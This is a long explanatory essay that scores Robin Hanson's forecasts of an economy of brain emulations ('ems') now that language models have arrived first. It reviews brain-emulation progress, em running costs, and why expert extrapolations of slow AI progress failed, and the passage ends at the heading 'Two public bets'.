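# How emulation-economy forecasts fared after language models arrived first

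## What did the emulation forecasters predict, and how can it be scored?

A brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to respond as that brain would. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. Science fiction writers have used the idea for decades, and some researchers treat it as an engineering goal. The organisers of the Oxford Martin School's *Workshop* (2007), a two-day meeting of neuroscientists and brain-scanning experts, described emulation as a possible "one-to-one modelling of the function of the human brain".

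Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, did more than anyone else to work out what an economy of brain emulations would be like. His main writings on it run from a 1994 essay to the 2018 edition of a long book. He calls a working emulation of a particular person an "em". On the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, he said that making one would involve scanning a person's brain, building a model that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and connecting it to artificial eyes, ears, hands and a mouth, so that it could talk and do a job. An em would have the memories and habits of the person scanned, and because it would be software, its owner could copy it. Most of Hanson's forecasts come from combining these two facts.

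He also assumed that ems would arrive before anyone built human-level artificial intelligence by other means, but language models came first. A language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable settings, that engineers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions and do tasks. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, so that it can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Neither is a model of anybody's brain, although language models learn from text that people wrote. But a language model is software, as an em is, so its operator can run one instance or a million, all identical when they start. These instances are copies as much as duplicated ems are.

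The forecasts are hard to score because the brain emulations they assume do not exist, language models are already in use, and much of the reasoning applies to any worker that can be copied.

### The 1994 argument: port the brain, don't rewrite it

Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) used the word "upload" for what he later called an em. He started from the premise that designing an intelligent system from scratch might be among the hardest design tasks people ever face. This was his impression after nine years of AI research, and he noted that many AI researchers disagreed.

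Computer hardware, meanwhile, would keep getting cheaper whether or not anyone understood intelligence. For a long period, computers could have roughly the raw power of a human brain while nobody knew what program to run on them. Hanson thought machines in that period might beat people at many particular tasks, and people might wear or carry all sorts of computer aids. But he claimed that human labour would still matter, so that taking away a good share of it would also take away a substantial share of output. A footnote gives the kind of economic model he had in mind, in which output is roughly a product of powers of labour and of other capital, Y = L^a × K^b. If a is 0.6, for example, halving labour L while leaving capital K alone cuts output Y by about a third, and no amount of capital makes up for having no labour at all. Human-level AI would break the model, because it would be capital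 that does labour's job. Without it, human minds stay scarce and valuable, and finding a way to make more of them would be very profitable.

On this argument, the way to make more is to model the small parts of the brain. Researchers would first identify units such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells, each with a limited number of internal states and ways to affect its neighbours, and learn how the state of each kind of unit changes as it interacts. Hanson thought that a good enough model must exist, even if it was hard to find, because ordinary physics is local and finite and because brain states survive small disturbances. Researchers would then take a real brain apart, record every unit, its state and its connections, and run a model of the whole brain on a computer. If the models of the units are good enough, the emulation should behave like the original person at the level that matters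 to an employer or a friend, even though it gets many small details wrong.

In Hanson's scenario, people can emulate a brain without knowing how it thinks. He compared the procedure to "porting" software, which means moving a program to a new kind of computer without rewriting it. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, a later interview with the science journalist John Horgan, he described two ways to get an old program onto a new machine. Someone can either watch the program, guess how it works and write a replacement, or write an emulator, which makes the new machine behave like the old one, and run the program unchanged. Writing an emulator requires understanding the old machine's instructions but not the program. In this comparison, the brain's cells correspond to the machine, so emulation needs three technologies: cheap computers, scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, and a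 signal-processing model for every type of brain cell.

Hanson expected that an emulation that got important details wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotion, could be worthless because it would go mad or attempt suicide. A good emulation could start earning money with very crude hands and eyes, for example by writing novels or doing mathematics. Once investors saw that, they would pay for more, and the change would be sudden. He called the day this investment began a "dawn" and thought its consequences were easier to foresee than the decades leading up to it.

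Hanson's argument requires only that emulation be easier than design, not that it be easy. But it includes just two ways of getting a mind into a computer: writing one, which requires understanding how it works, or porting one, which does not. Language models fit neither category. Engineers write a short training procedure, which produces a program whose organisation they understand poorly. This route shares the advantage Hanson saw in porting, that engineers need not understand how the result works, and it requires no brain scanner.

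The essay also says when its forecasts might stop applying, which matters for scoring it. Hanson wrote that the upload era would end when human-level AI became available at competitive hardware costs, or when people learned enough about the brain's high-level organisation to modify minds substantially. Many of the consequences he had described might then no longer apply. By that rule, the upload era never begins if good enough and cheap enough AI comes first. Hanson allowed for this in a footnote, where he noted that he would give readers the same advice in case AI came before uploads, which was to hold other assets and not depend on wages alone.

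### The method and claims of *The Age of Em*

Twenty-two years later, Hanson expanded the essay into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), which was reissued in 2018 with four new sections and 18 percent more text. *The Age of Em* describes a whole society of ems, including details such as the cooling pipes in its cities and how ems swear. Hanson assumed that ems are cheap to make, then applied consensus results from physics, computing, economics and the other social sciences to build a consistent picture. Where the science left a choice open, he took either the most likely value or one simple enough to reason with. Critics have doubted that anyone can hold the rest of social science fixed while one technology changes so much.

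The book is therefore one long conditional forecast. When it came out, Hanson explained in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) that he was analysing the world that results if ems are the first cheap human-level AI. A year later, in a letter headed *The Age of EM*, Hanson (2017) wrote that the book's forecasts did not depend much on when the change would come. They do, however, depend heavily on what comes first. *AGI Timelines* (2016), a blog post from the week after the book's publication, identified the slow arrival of AI that is not based on ems as one of the book's most important assumptions.

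Hanson expected ems "within perhaps a century", and judged from past progress that other AI would then be less than halfway to human level. His blog post *Researcher Returns Diminish* explains why even the halfway point would leave time for a long em era. He estimated that conventional AI, at its past rate of progress, needed two to four centuries to reach human level in a typical subfield. The world economy doubles about every fifteen years, so the middle estimate of three centuries contains twenty doublings. If ems arrived at the halfway point, ten doublings would remain, which an em economy that doubles every month would complete in ten months. Ems would typically run fast enough to experience a career of a century or more during each doubling, so for them the era would last at least a thousand years.

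In the same post he wrote that the estimate of a century "isn't central". The order of arrival was central, and he thought ems would come before conventional human-level AI even if they took many centuries. His arithmetic supports this, because a later date for ems doesn't weaken the scenario if AI is just as slow, but no doublings remain if AI is already at human level.

The other claims describe life after ems arrive. Hanson held that the minds themselves would hardly change. Brains are complex and poorly understood, so engineers could apply a limited set of useful "tweaks" but could not reorganise an em into something better. He also predicted that wages would fall close to subsistence, which for an em means the cost of keeping it running, mainly hardware and energy. Wages would fall this far because someone would keep making copies for as long as a job paid more than a copy cost. Once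 about 1,000 scanned people competed for jobs and about 1,000 tweaks were available, he expected almost all wages to drop to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware and its supporting utilities.

Hanson predicted that most ems at any moment would be short-lived copies, which he calls "spurs". An em would make a spur at the start of a working day, and the spur would end or retire by the end of that day. Many spur tasks would take an hour of subjective time. He estimated that using spurs would cut costs by a factor of two or three, but whatever a spur might have learned would be lost.

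Hanson predicted that the whole economy would double every few weeks, and he based this figure on two things. The first is the time a present-day factory would need to produce its own mass in products, since factories in an em economy can make workers as fast as they make anything else. The second is the history of economic growth. In a talk on the book, Hanson gave doubling times of roughly a quarter of a million years for foragers, a thousand years for farmers and fifteen years for industry, and extended the series to a doubling about every month. He expected that pace to last a year or two before something else happened, but he did not know what.

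Hanson stated openly that all of these predictions assume markets are usually competitive and lightly regulated. He acknowledged that strong global coordination could restrict copying and so prevent low wages, but thought the necessary surveillance would be hard to manage. He also briefly discussed variations outside the book's main scenario, including laws against copying and faster progress in AI software.

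### How confident was he?

Hanson at first predicted less than the detail of his work might suggest. His figures come from his book, *The Age of Em*, and from a blog post of 9 July 2019, *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, which Arjun Panickssery's collection *Our Future* reprints with its date. In the book, he expected his analysis to be useful in at least 30 percent of future situations if his key assumptions held, and in at least 5 percent without that condition.

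If the analysis is useful only when the assumptions hold, the two figures imply that Hanson gave the assumptions about a one in six chance (0.05 divided by 0.30). This estimate is rough because both figures are lower bounds. It also covers all the assumptions jointly, so he could have been much surer of any single one, including the order of arrival. Even so, it is hard to read the book as a confident prediction that the em era was coming. When Horgan asked whether it was a prediction or a thought experiment, Hanson answered that the scenario might not happen, and that any scenario with at least a one percent chance deserved a book.

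In the 2019 post he changed his estimate substantially, giving an "unconditional 80% chance" that the book would be a useful guide, and he offered to bet at even odds. His loosely worded claim, introduced with "something like", is that within some number D of economic doublings "after ems are as cheap as the median human worker", em work will for a time earn more than X percent of the world's income, and while that lasts the book "will be a useful guide to that world".

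"Unconditional" is an odd word for this claim, because the period it covers begins only once ems are cheap. The success of language models therefore cannot refute it, and if nobody ever builds a cheap em, it can never be scored. D and X are also left unspecified. The post does mention a case in which ems collect only 10 percent of world income, and Hanson thought the scenario would still be pretty relevant then, which gives some idea of how low X might be.

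Going from 5 percent to 80 percent multiplies the odds by 76, from 1:19 to 4:1. He based the change on an argument rather than on news from brain-scanning laboratories. He argued that old technologies often survive alongside better ones when they have a wide range of uses, as wood has alongside steel. Mental work covers an enormous range, so cheap ems should still find plenty of jobs even if other software already did most of it. Only a sudden breakthrough by a single team would prevent this, and he thought that scenario "pretty crazy". Part of the jump comes from a change in the claim. The 2016 scenario needed other AI to be less than halfway to human level, while the 2019 version needs only that ems can still earn a living next to it. Even allowing for that change, the analogy with wood and steel is weak support for so large a shift.

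Hanson bet the researcher Matthew Barnett that ems will come before human-level AI built from scratch. Barnett put the question to users of the forecasting site Metaculus in *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, and by about September 2024 the 71 who had answered gave Hanson a 3 percent chance. Hanson (2026) presented the em scenario again in *The Age of EM*, a recorded talk.

### Scoring a forecast whose premise has not come true

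The forecast "if ems become cheap, wages will fall to near the cost of hardware" should not be marked true or false, because there are no ems. Nothing has contradicted it, but its condition has not been met. Gamblers treat a bet that depends on a horse running in the same way, and everyone gets their money back if the horse does not run.

Discarding every forecast whose premise fails would leave very little to score, however, and it would be too lenient. Someone who writes 500 pages on a premise has at least suggested that it deserves attention, and the premise can be scored separately. Careful surveys now collect both a probability for the premise and a forecast that assumes it. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a study of what economists, AI company staff and others expect for the United States, asked for unconditional forecasts of economic growth and then for forecasts that assume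 rapid AI progress. The economists gave rapid progress a 14 percent chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, which has the same title. If AI progress turns out to be slow, their forecasts for the rapid case will go untested, but the 14 percent can still be scored.

Hanson's claims divide along similar lines, except that the consequences split into two groups. Some claims make up the premise, which covers the arrival of ems, roughly when they come, ahead of what, and into what sort of market. Others follow from copying alone. If a worker is a file, one course of training can serve a million workers, and a seller can add workers until the price falls to the cost of running them. That reasoning doesn't depend on emulating a brain. It should hold for any copyable worker who is good enough at the job, so language models test it in a way Hanson did not plan.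 The remaining claims follow from human psychology. Hanson expected ems to work perhaps twelve hours a day, to be most productive at a subjective age of 50 or more, and to grow too inflexible to compete within a few subjective centuries, all because they would be people. These claims apply to a language model only where it shares the human trait in question.

Some predictions depend on both software and psychology. Hanson's prediction that most copies would be short-lived assumes that copies are cheap to start, which is a fact about software, and that workers do not mind ending, which he based on psychology. He thought ems would see the end of a spur as a stretch of work they had chosen not to remember, rather than as death. If AI agents turn out to work mainly through brief copies, that supports the assumption about cost but not the one about attitudes to death.

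A claim should also get credit only when the cause its author named is at work. Hanson predicted that competition among copies would push the price of mental work down to the cost of the hardware. If the price of some kind of mental work fell that far because a company was selling its model below cost with investors' money, his forecast should get no credit. Failures should be scored the same way. If a government banned the copying of workers and wages stayed high, the failure should count against the assumption of light regulation rather than the wage claim.

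If a forecaster can always reply that the cause a forecast required was missing, the forecast can never be scored as wrong. To prevent this, the scorer should use separate evidence to decide whether the cause is present before looking at the outcome. The table lists the main claims and the cause each one requires.

| Claim | Kind | Cause that has to be at work |
|---|---|---|
| Ems arrive within about a century, ahead of other human-level AI | Premise | Scans and cell models become good enough to run a person |
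| Other AI is less than halfway to human level when ems arrive | Premise | Conventional AI keeps to its past rate of progress |
| Engineers can make only limited tweaks to minds | Premise, though the reasoning could extend to other complex minds | Minds are too tangled for anyone to redesign usefully |
| Markets are competitive and lightly regulated | Premise | Rival sellers exist and nobody effectively limits copying |
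| Wages fall to within about four times the cost of hardware | Copying | Sellers add copies for as long as a job pays more than a copy costs |
| The economy doubles every few weeks | Copying, plus a historical trend | Factories make workers as fast as they make other capital |
| Most workers are short-lived copies | Copying and psychology | Copies are cheap to start, and workers accept ending |
| Workers put in long hours, peak late and eventually retire | Psychology | Human habits and ageing carry over from the scanned brain |

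*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review posted on the forum LessWrong, offers a good test for deciding how much a hit or a miss should count. It revisits a debate that began in 2008 between Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who at the time hoped to build a self-improving AI himself. For each disagreement, the reviewer asked how much later events would have surprised someone who believed Hanson, compared with someone who believed Yudkowsky. This avoids arguments over whether a prediction was literally fulfilled, and it gives no credit for predicting what everybody expected.

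Surprise can be measured in bits. An outcome you gave probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a probability of one half gives one bit and a quarter gives two. The debaters used this unit themselves. In *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky (2008) asked how surprised Hanson would be if his series of ever faster growth eras failed to continue. Hanson replied that he gave this a chance of between a quarter and a half, so it would be "only one or two bits of surprise".

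The order of arrival can be scored the same way. In a companion post, Hanson wrote that he and Yudkowsky "disagree modestly" about whether emulation or directly programmed AI was more likely to succeed first, with Hanson favouring emulation. He gave no figures. Suppose that one forecaster gave emulation a 55 percent chance of coming first, another gave it 45 percent, and AI then arrived first. The first forecaster, who had given AI 45 percent, scores 1.15 bits of surprise, and the second, who had given it 55 percent, scores 0.86. The evidence favours the second by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.2 to 1. Someone who had trusted both equally should now put 55 percent on the second having the better picture of the world. It would take about twelve independent results of this size, all favouring the same forecaster, to reach odds of ten to one.

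*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* treats AI's lead over brain emulations as only slight evidence in Yudkowsky's favour. That is right given what Yudkowsky and Hanson wrote in 2008, when both stressed how uncertain their dates were and neither staked much on which technology would come first.

Hanson's later wording was stronger than his 2008 wording. By the time of *Researcher Returns Diminish*, he was writing that ems would come first even if they took many centuries, which implies a probability well above 55 percent. If we read this as 90 percent, which is a guess at his meaning, then his penalty for AI arriving first is 3.3 bits, and the evidence favours our 45 percent forecaster by 0.55/0.10, or 5.5 to 1. The same event therefore counts several times as heavily against the book's premise as against his remark in the debate.

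This literature is hard to score largely because it requires this kind of guessing. The LessWrong reviewer complained that searching 700 pages of debate for clear predictions was painful, and commenters disputed several of the verdicts. Hanson's numerical forecasts are easier to score. In the same 2008 post, he wrote that reasonable projections of existing trends put emulation about two to six decades away, or between 2028 and 2068. That window has not opened yet, so for now the estimate can only be judged by progress in scanning brains and modelling their cells.

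## How close is human brain emulation?

Emulation needs the three technologies Hanson listed: brain scans, models of each type of cell, and cheap computers. *Whole brain emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) is a technical roadmap for developing them. Both authors worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and their report grew out of the 2007 workshop. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes emulation research, lists Hanson among the workshop participants who contributed to the report.

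Sandberg and Bostrom thought people could reach emulation by extrapolating existing technology, but did not think the same of artificial intelligence. Their expectations for the three requirements depend on the assumption that, at some intermediate level of detail, a good enough model captures everything at lower levels and produces everything at higher ones. That level determines what a scan must record. For the cell models, the roadmap assumed that scientists could understand the parts at that level well enough to simulate them accurately. For computing, it assumed that some existing or forthcoming machine could run the model. It also allowed that the model might need to include some of the body, but not all of it.

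Nobody yet knows which level is the right one.

### A map, a simulation and an emulation

News about digital brains tends to confuse wiring diagrams, simulations and emulations. A wiring diagram, or connectome, maps which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses (the contacts where one neuron affects another). It does nothing by itself. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) takes its definitions of simulation and emulation from the roadmap. A simulation gives the same outputs as the brain for the same inputs, however it works internally. An emulation does so by reproducing the brain's internal causes at a chosen level of detail.

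A language model trained on somebody's diary can imitate the writer's style, but if someone asks about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. An employer might not care about the difference on a routine day, but it would matter as soon as the work involved something new.

Realistic behaviour is therefore weak evidence of emulation. Tuthill and colleagues showed this in *The digital sphinx* (2026) with a deliberately absurd experiment. They fed sensory signals from a simulated fly's body into the connectome of a worm, which has no legs, and trained an artificial neural network to turn the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs. The result walks very much like a fly.

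In September 2026, the release of a new fly connectome prompted many online demonstrations, including a fly that plays the rhythm game Beat Saber. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) wrote, "We have not uploaded flies." He found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had overtrained on one track and made little use of what it saw.

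### How far each requirement has come

Scanning has improved the most. The first worm connectome, from 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron, while recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. FlyWire, a research consortium, published a map of a female fly's whole brain in 2024. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes the September 2026 map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the largest to date. A map of a larval zebrafish's brain may follow, since Harvard and Google have released images of a whole fish brain for researchers to proofread together.

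In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and that correcting the computer's tracing errors by hand would add $7–21 billion. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), now sees a way to map the whole brain for about $100 million. He credits AI software that cuts human proofreading about eightyfold, protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, and swelling brain tissue to twenty times its size so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve it. Mapping a human brain is still far off. To do it for a billion dollars, the cost would have to fall another ten-thousandfold, to about one cent per neuron.

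The cell models are less advanced. A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not how strong they are, how long signals take to cross them, or how each neuron responds electrically. In a 2024 fly simulation, a Berkeley group handled the missing data by giving every neuron identical properties and setting each connection's strength in proportion to its synapse count. When the group activated the sugar-sensing neurons, the model reproduced part of the fly's feeding response. This was a good result for such a crude method, but most of the simulated neurons did not fire during the test.

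Biologists have had a worm connectome for forty years and now have about ten, each covering roughly 300 neurons, but there is still no faithful worm emulation, partly because connectomes leave out information that matters. In an experiment described by Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers stimulated individual worm neurons with light and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often took routes that the wiring diagram did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses.

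To fit a model properly, scientists need recordings of what the neurons do in a living animal. No one has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. The most recorded so far is about half of the neurons in the worm and about a million in the mouse, or roughly one percent of the mouse's brain. The report's short companion, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), names experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

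Some groups are trying to fill the gaps with machine learning. A team at the Janelia research campus in the United States linked each of a digital fly's 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it, and connected thousands of bristles and other sensors. In *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, 许 (2026) reported from a neuroscience conference in November that cues to walk left or right produced activity similar to that of living flies in the neurons running down from the brain. This is better evidence than a realistic walk because it tests part of the mechanism.

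Computing power is the least pressing problem for small brains. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), by a hobbyist, runs all 166,700 neurons of the male fly at 1.46 times natural speed on a home graphics card. For a human brain, computing power is still a serious constraint. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 GPUs, the chips that also run AI models. The simulation ran at 1/120th of natural speed and covered about five minutes of brain time. The team had extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan and given each neuron only a tenth to a fifth of the synapses a real one has. Even with so few synapses, the chips spent much of their time waiting for messages from one another.

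The table combines figures from Zanichelli and colleagues, Schons, the zebrafish release and the Allen Institute, a research institute in Seattle.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring diagram | Most advanced models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | Complete, about ten times over | Crawling in a simulated body |
| Larval zebrafish | About 187,000 cell bodies in the dataset | Images complete, proofreading under way | Single reflexes, such as following moving scenery |
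| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete for both sexes | Parts of feeding, grooming and walking |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex, about 0.2 percent of the brain | 230,000 neurons of visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre, under a millionth of the brain | Simplified neurons with guessed wiring |

### Why learning is the hardest part

Brains store what they learn by changing their connections. Some synapses strengthen or weaken for a few seconds and others for hours, and over days and weeks neurons grow new connections and prune old ones. Most brain models leave out all but the fastest of these changes. Their builders set the connection strengths only once, so the model can react to events but keeps no lasting trace of them. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes a typical case, a virtual fly that the company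 Eon Systems showed in March. The fly walks, turns and grooms its antennae but cannot form a memory.

A human brain emulation with frozen connections might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, which is little use to an employer. Language models also work with frozen connections, but they can reread the text of their task so far, and a brain has no such transcript.

The rules by which synapses change are hard to find because the most detailed imaging requires slicing or swelling dead tissue, so each brain yields one snapshot. Scientists can't image a synapse at that resolution, let the animal carry on, and image it again later. Sleep, hormones, stress and drugs also affect learning, through chemistry that current models mostly omit. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might begin as a recognisable person and then gradually change, as people can on long-term medication. Hanson had worried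 that a poor emulation would go mad, and this drift could have the same result more slowly.

Zanichelli and colleagues say a model must have full plasticity, including the growth and pruning of connections, to count as an emulation. None of the models they rated scored highly on every dimension.

### When might it arrive?

Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fly or a larval fish in three to eight years. If that succeeds, he guesses that a mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the cost could be ten times higher and the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years.

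The late 2040s fall in the middle of the window from 2028 to 2068 that Hanson gave in 2008. Even if the first human emulation came fifty years later than that, it would still arrive within the century he allowed in *The Age of Em*. His estimate for emulation still looks reasonable, so the problem with his premise is how long he thought other AI would take.

Schons, however, is forecasting an emulation of a generic human brain, built from data on many people and containing no one's memories. Hanson's ems are valuable because each starts with a skilled person's training. A generic emulation would have to learn a trade first, which it could do only if its builders had solved the problem of plasticity. Schons gives no date for the further step of emulating a particular worker.

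### What an hour of em labour would cost

Even if all of this works, a rough estimate one author made in 2026 with the help of an AI model suggests that ems would be extremely expensive to run. The limiting factor is memory. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, and the computer has to hold the state of every one, active or not. With some plausible savings, this takes about two petabytes. The estimate assumes GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so one em needs roughly 20,000 of them. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost $40,000 an hour.

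Running the em faster lowers the cost of each hour of its work, but the chips limit how fast it can run. The model updates its neurons every tenth of a millisecond of brain time, and all the chips must finish one update before they start the next. At five times human speed, they have 20 microseconds per update, and the neuron calculations take about 11 of those. At ten times human speed, they would have only 10 microseconds, which is not enough. An hour of em work therefore costs between $8,000 (at five times human speed) and $40,000 (at human speed), or 40 to 200 times the roughly $200 for a senior knowledge worker. The author's full range is 10,000 to 40,000 chips, and the low end would halve the em's cost while the high end would double it.

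These are today's prices for a machine that is probably decades away. Fewer than eight halvings of the hardware price would close a 200-fold gap. If prices halved every two and a half years, for example, an em would cost less than the senior worker by the late 2040s. The comparison with human pay is therefore a weak argument against a later em era.

The comparison with AI is more damaging, because AI runs on the same chips and gets cheaper along with them. By the same estimate, the 20,000 GPUs that run one em could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a frontier language model, at 8 to 16 GPUs each. If future models need 100 GPUs each, one em would still compete with 200 copies running on the same amount of hardware.

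### Could ems find work after AI?

Better scans would lower the cost of making an em, but not the cost of running it. Engineers might lower the running cost by training a smaller neural network to reproduce what the full emulation does. The researcher Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that about 10^15 operations per second would match the brain's cognitive work, up to a thousand times fewer than a detailed emulation needs. If engineers could cut both computation and memory by a factor of a thousand, the running cost would fall from $40,000 an hour to $40.

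The difficulty is getting the training data. A few seconds of behaviour are probably easy to copy, but how a person's beliefs and skills develop over years is harder, because the obvious way to collect examples is to run the full emulation for years. At the prices above, one subjective year costs between $70 million and $350 million. By the roadmap's definitions, a network that only copies the em's behaviour is also a simulation, with the same weakness as the model trained on a diary.

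AI could also speed up the neuroscience. Schons doubts that it would help as much as people hope, because the work is a long chain of physical steps whose pace depends on chemistry. The cost estimate's author is more optimistic, but still thinks that even a superintelligent AI would need at least six months, and more likely over a year. Cultured neurons alone take one to three months to mature, and any sensible project would test the method on mice first. Either way, ems come second, because an AI that can do decades of neuroscience in a year can presumably do most of the jobs that ems would do.

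Hanson's bet with Barnett concerns only whether ems arrive before other AI, so he could lose it and still be right that ems later find plenty of work, as wood did alongside steel. Some customers might want a particular person's judgement or values and accept no substitute. Governments might also halt other AI as too dangerous, which would leave ems as the main way to make more digital minds. The cost estimate's author put the chance that such a halt holds and ems are useful at about one percent.

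But the same author also argues that brains are poorly designed for office work. They evolved under tight physical limits, and much of what they do is of no use to an employer. A compressed em would have the same inefficiency. AI would also have to stop improving at about the point where it made ems possible, which seems unlikely.

The comparison with wood is also weak because ems and AI agents would compete for the same chips. People still use wood alongside steel partly because growing trees uses up no iron ore. An owner would run an em only if it earned more per hour than the hundreds of AI copies that could run in its place, which looks very unlikely for ordinary mental work.

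Ems that don't need to earn a living are easier to imagine. Sandberg and Bostrom mentioned backup copies and "digital immortality" among the possible uses of emulation, and people might pay for those however cheap AI became. Such ems would live off savings, and a society of them would have little in common with Hanson's economy of workers on subsistence wages.

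## Why did the forecasts of slow AI progress fail?

Hanson's premise required conventional AI to be centuries away. He took that figure from a question he began putting to other researchers in 2012.

### Asking researchers how far they had come

Hanson left AI research in 1993. In the summer of 2012 he presented a paper at a conference on probability in AI, where the demonstration that impressed him most was a program that described short videos in sentences. Human judges rated 26.7 percent of its sentences true of the video, and thought 7.9 percent described something important in it. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson praised this as steady progress on a very hard problem. He guessed that his old area had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years, without noticeable acceleration. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed.

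For the next five years he asked experts he met at workshops and talks how far their own subfields had come in twenty years, as a share of the distance from the starting point to human-level ability. He trusted their judgment of their subfield's past more than their forecasts. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that researchers asked when AI will match people tend to answer 40 or 50 years, but give much later dates when asked when most people will lose their jobs. He also asked the experts to judge their subfield as people had defined it twenty years earlier, so that nobody could redefine it to fit its successes.

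If a subfield covers a share f of the distance to human-level ability in 20 years, the whole distance takes 20/f years at the same pace, of which 20/f − 20 remain. A share of 5 percent leaves 380 years, and a share of 10 percent leaves 180. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, "and maybe a great many centuries". The table applies the formula to some of the answers listed in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*.

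| Subfield | Respondent and year | Share covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Human level at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | Not given | 2093 |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | None | 2192 |
| Language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | Faster | 2196 |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | None | 2392 |
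| Early human vision | Timothy Meese, 2014 | 5% | Slower | 2394 |
| Robotics | Jeff Legault, 2016 | 5% | Faster | 2396 |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Under 1% | Faster | After 3990 |
| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings, 2013 | Already past human level | Not given | Before 1993 |

AI Impacts, a project that studies forecasts of AI, did the same calculation for the whole sample in *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*. The median was 372 years from 2020, or 2392, the same date that Mitchell's answer gives on its own.

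The sample had only about fifteen people. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that reviewed surveys of this kind in 2016, described them as "people Robin Hanson happened to ask about AI progress". Machine-learning researchers answered a similar question in a larger survey that year. The same arithmetic on their 107 usable answers gives a median of 36 years from 2020, a tenth of Hanson's figure.

Hanson suspected that the gap came from experience, since he had questioned only people with twenty years in their subfield. He was partly right. The larger survey had just eight such veterans, and their answers imply 142 years, while those of researchers with less than ten years in the field imply 24. Hanson valued long experience because veterans have seen more of the obstacles, but a veteran's average also includes more slow years. If a field has recently sped up, someone who joined five years ago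 can judge its current speed better than someone who joined in 1990. AI Impacts suggested both this explanation and the possibility that newcomers overrate what they have seen, and events since then favour the first.

### What the extrapolation assumed

The formula assumes a constant rate of progress, but some of Hanson's respondents had already told him the rate was changing. Of the nine who commented on pace, four said their subfield was speeding up, three saw no change and two saw a slowdown. Three of the four who reported acceleration did so in 2015 and 2016, and all three said the change had happened within the previous five years. At that time, researchers in one subfield after another were adopting deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Hanson added the answers to his post but did not change his estimate.

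Over such long distances, a changing rate makes an enormous difference. A subfield that covered 5 percent of the distance in the twenty years to 2012 moved a quarter of a percentage point a year, and at that speed it would arrive in 2392. If its speed had doubled every ten years from 2012 onward, it would arrive in about 2060. Doubling every five years gives about 2041, and doubling every two years gives 2026. These doubling times are only illustrations, but they show that the number 372 depends much more on the assumption of constant speed than on what the experts knew.

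Hanson also treated the subfields as separate. He argued in *The Age of Em* that a broadly capable AI would take even longer than human-level ability in a typical subfield, because it would need that ability in most of them. He told AI Impacts in 2019 that intelligence consists of many tools, none fully general, and that most of the value of tools lies in the specific ones. If so, progress in translation does little for programming, and researchers have to work on each subfield separately.

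AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* raised another possibility, that a few fast-growing subfields might produce the full range of human skills without contributions from the rest. Language modelling turned out to be such a subfield, since the same networks got better at translating, summarising, answering questions and writing programs.

Many people inside the field missed this too. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher who studied language models closely, reviewed his own talks from about 2018 to 2021. He reports in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* that he had seen the models as toys, perhaps useful for single tasks such as translation, even after the release of GPT-3. So Hanson could have consulted better experts and still been told that each task was a separate problem.

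Hanson still assumed, as he had in 1994, that people must understand a mind in order to write one, so he asked the people who wrote the algorithms how fast they were progressing. Once engineers could improve a model by giving it more data, more computing power and better training, a researcher's sense of how quickly the field was gaining insight became a worse guide to how quickly its programs would improve. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree partly about how far this counts as one large insight or many small ones.

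The forecasts failed more because progress sped up than because they treated the subfields of AI separately. Suppose someone in 2013 had guessed correctly that progress in language would bring the other subfields along with it. Cardie's answer of 20 percent, the highest for any subfield still short of human level, would still have led that person to forecast human-level AI in 2093. Only a large change of speed can account for the models of 2026. General training helps to explain that change, because a single investment now paid off in many tasks, which made much bigger investments worthwhile.

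Hanson also held conventional AI to a harder standard than ems. He thought the first ems could earn a living with crude hands and eyes, but his survey counted robotic grasping, where progress was slowest, alongside language. AI that is good at office work but poor at handling objects could take most of the jobs he expected the first ems to do and still be far from human level in several of his subfields.

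### Two public bets

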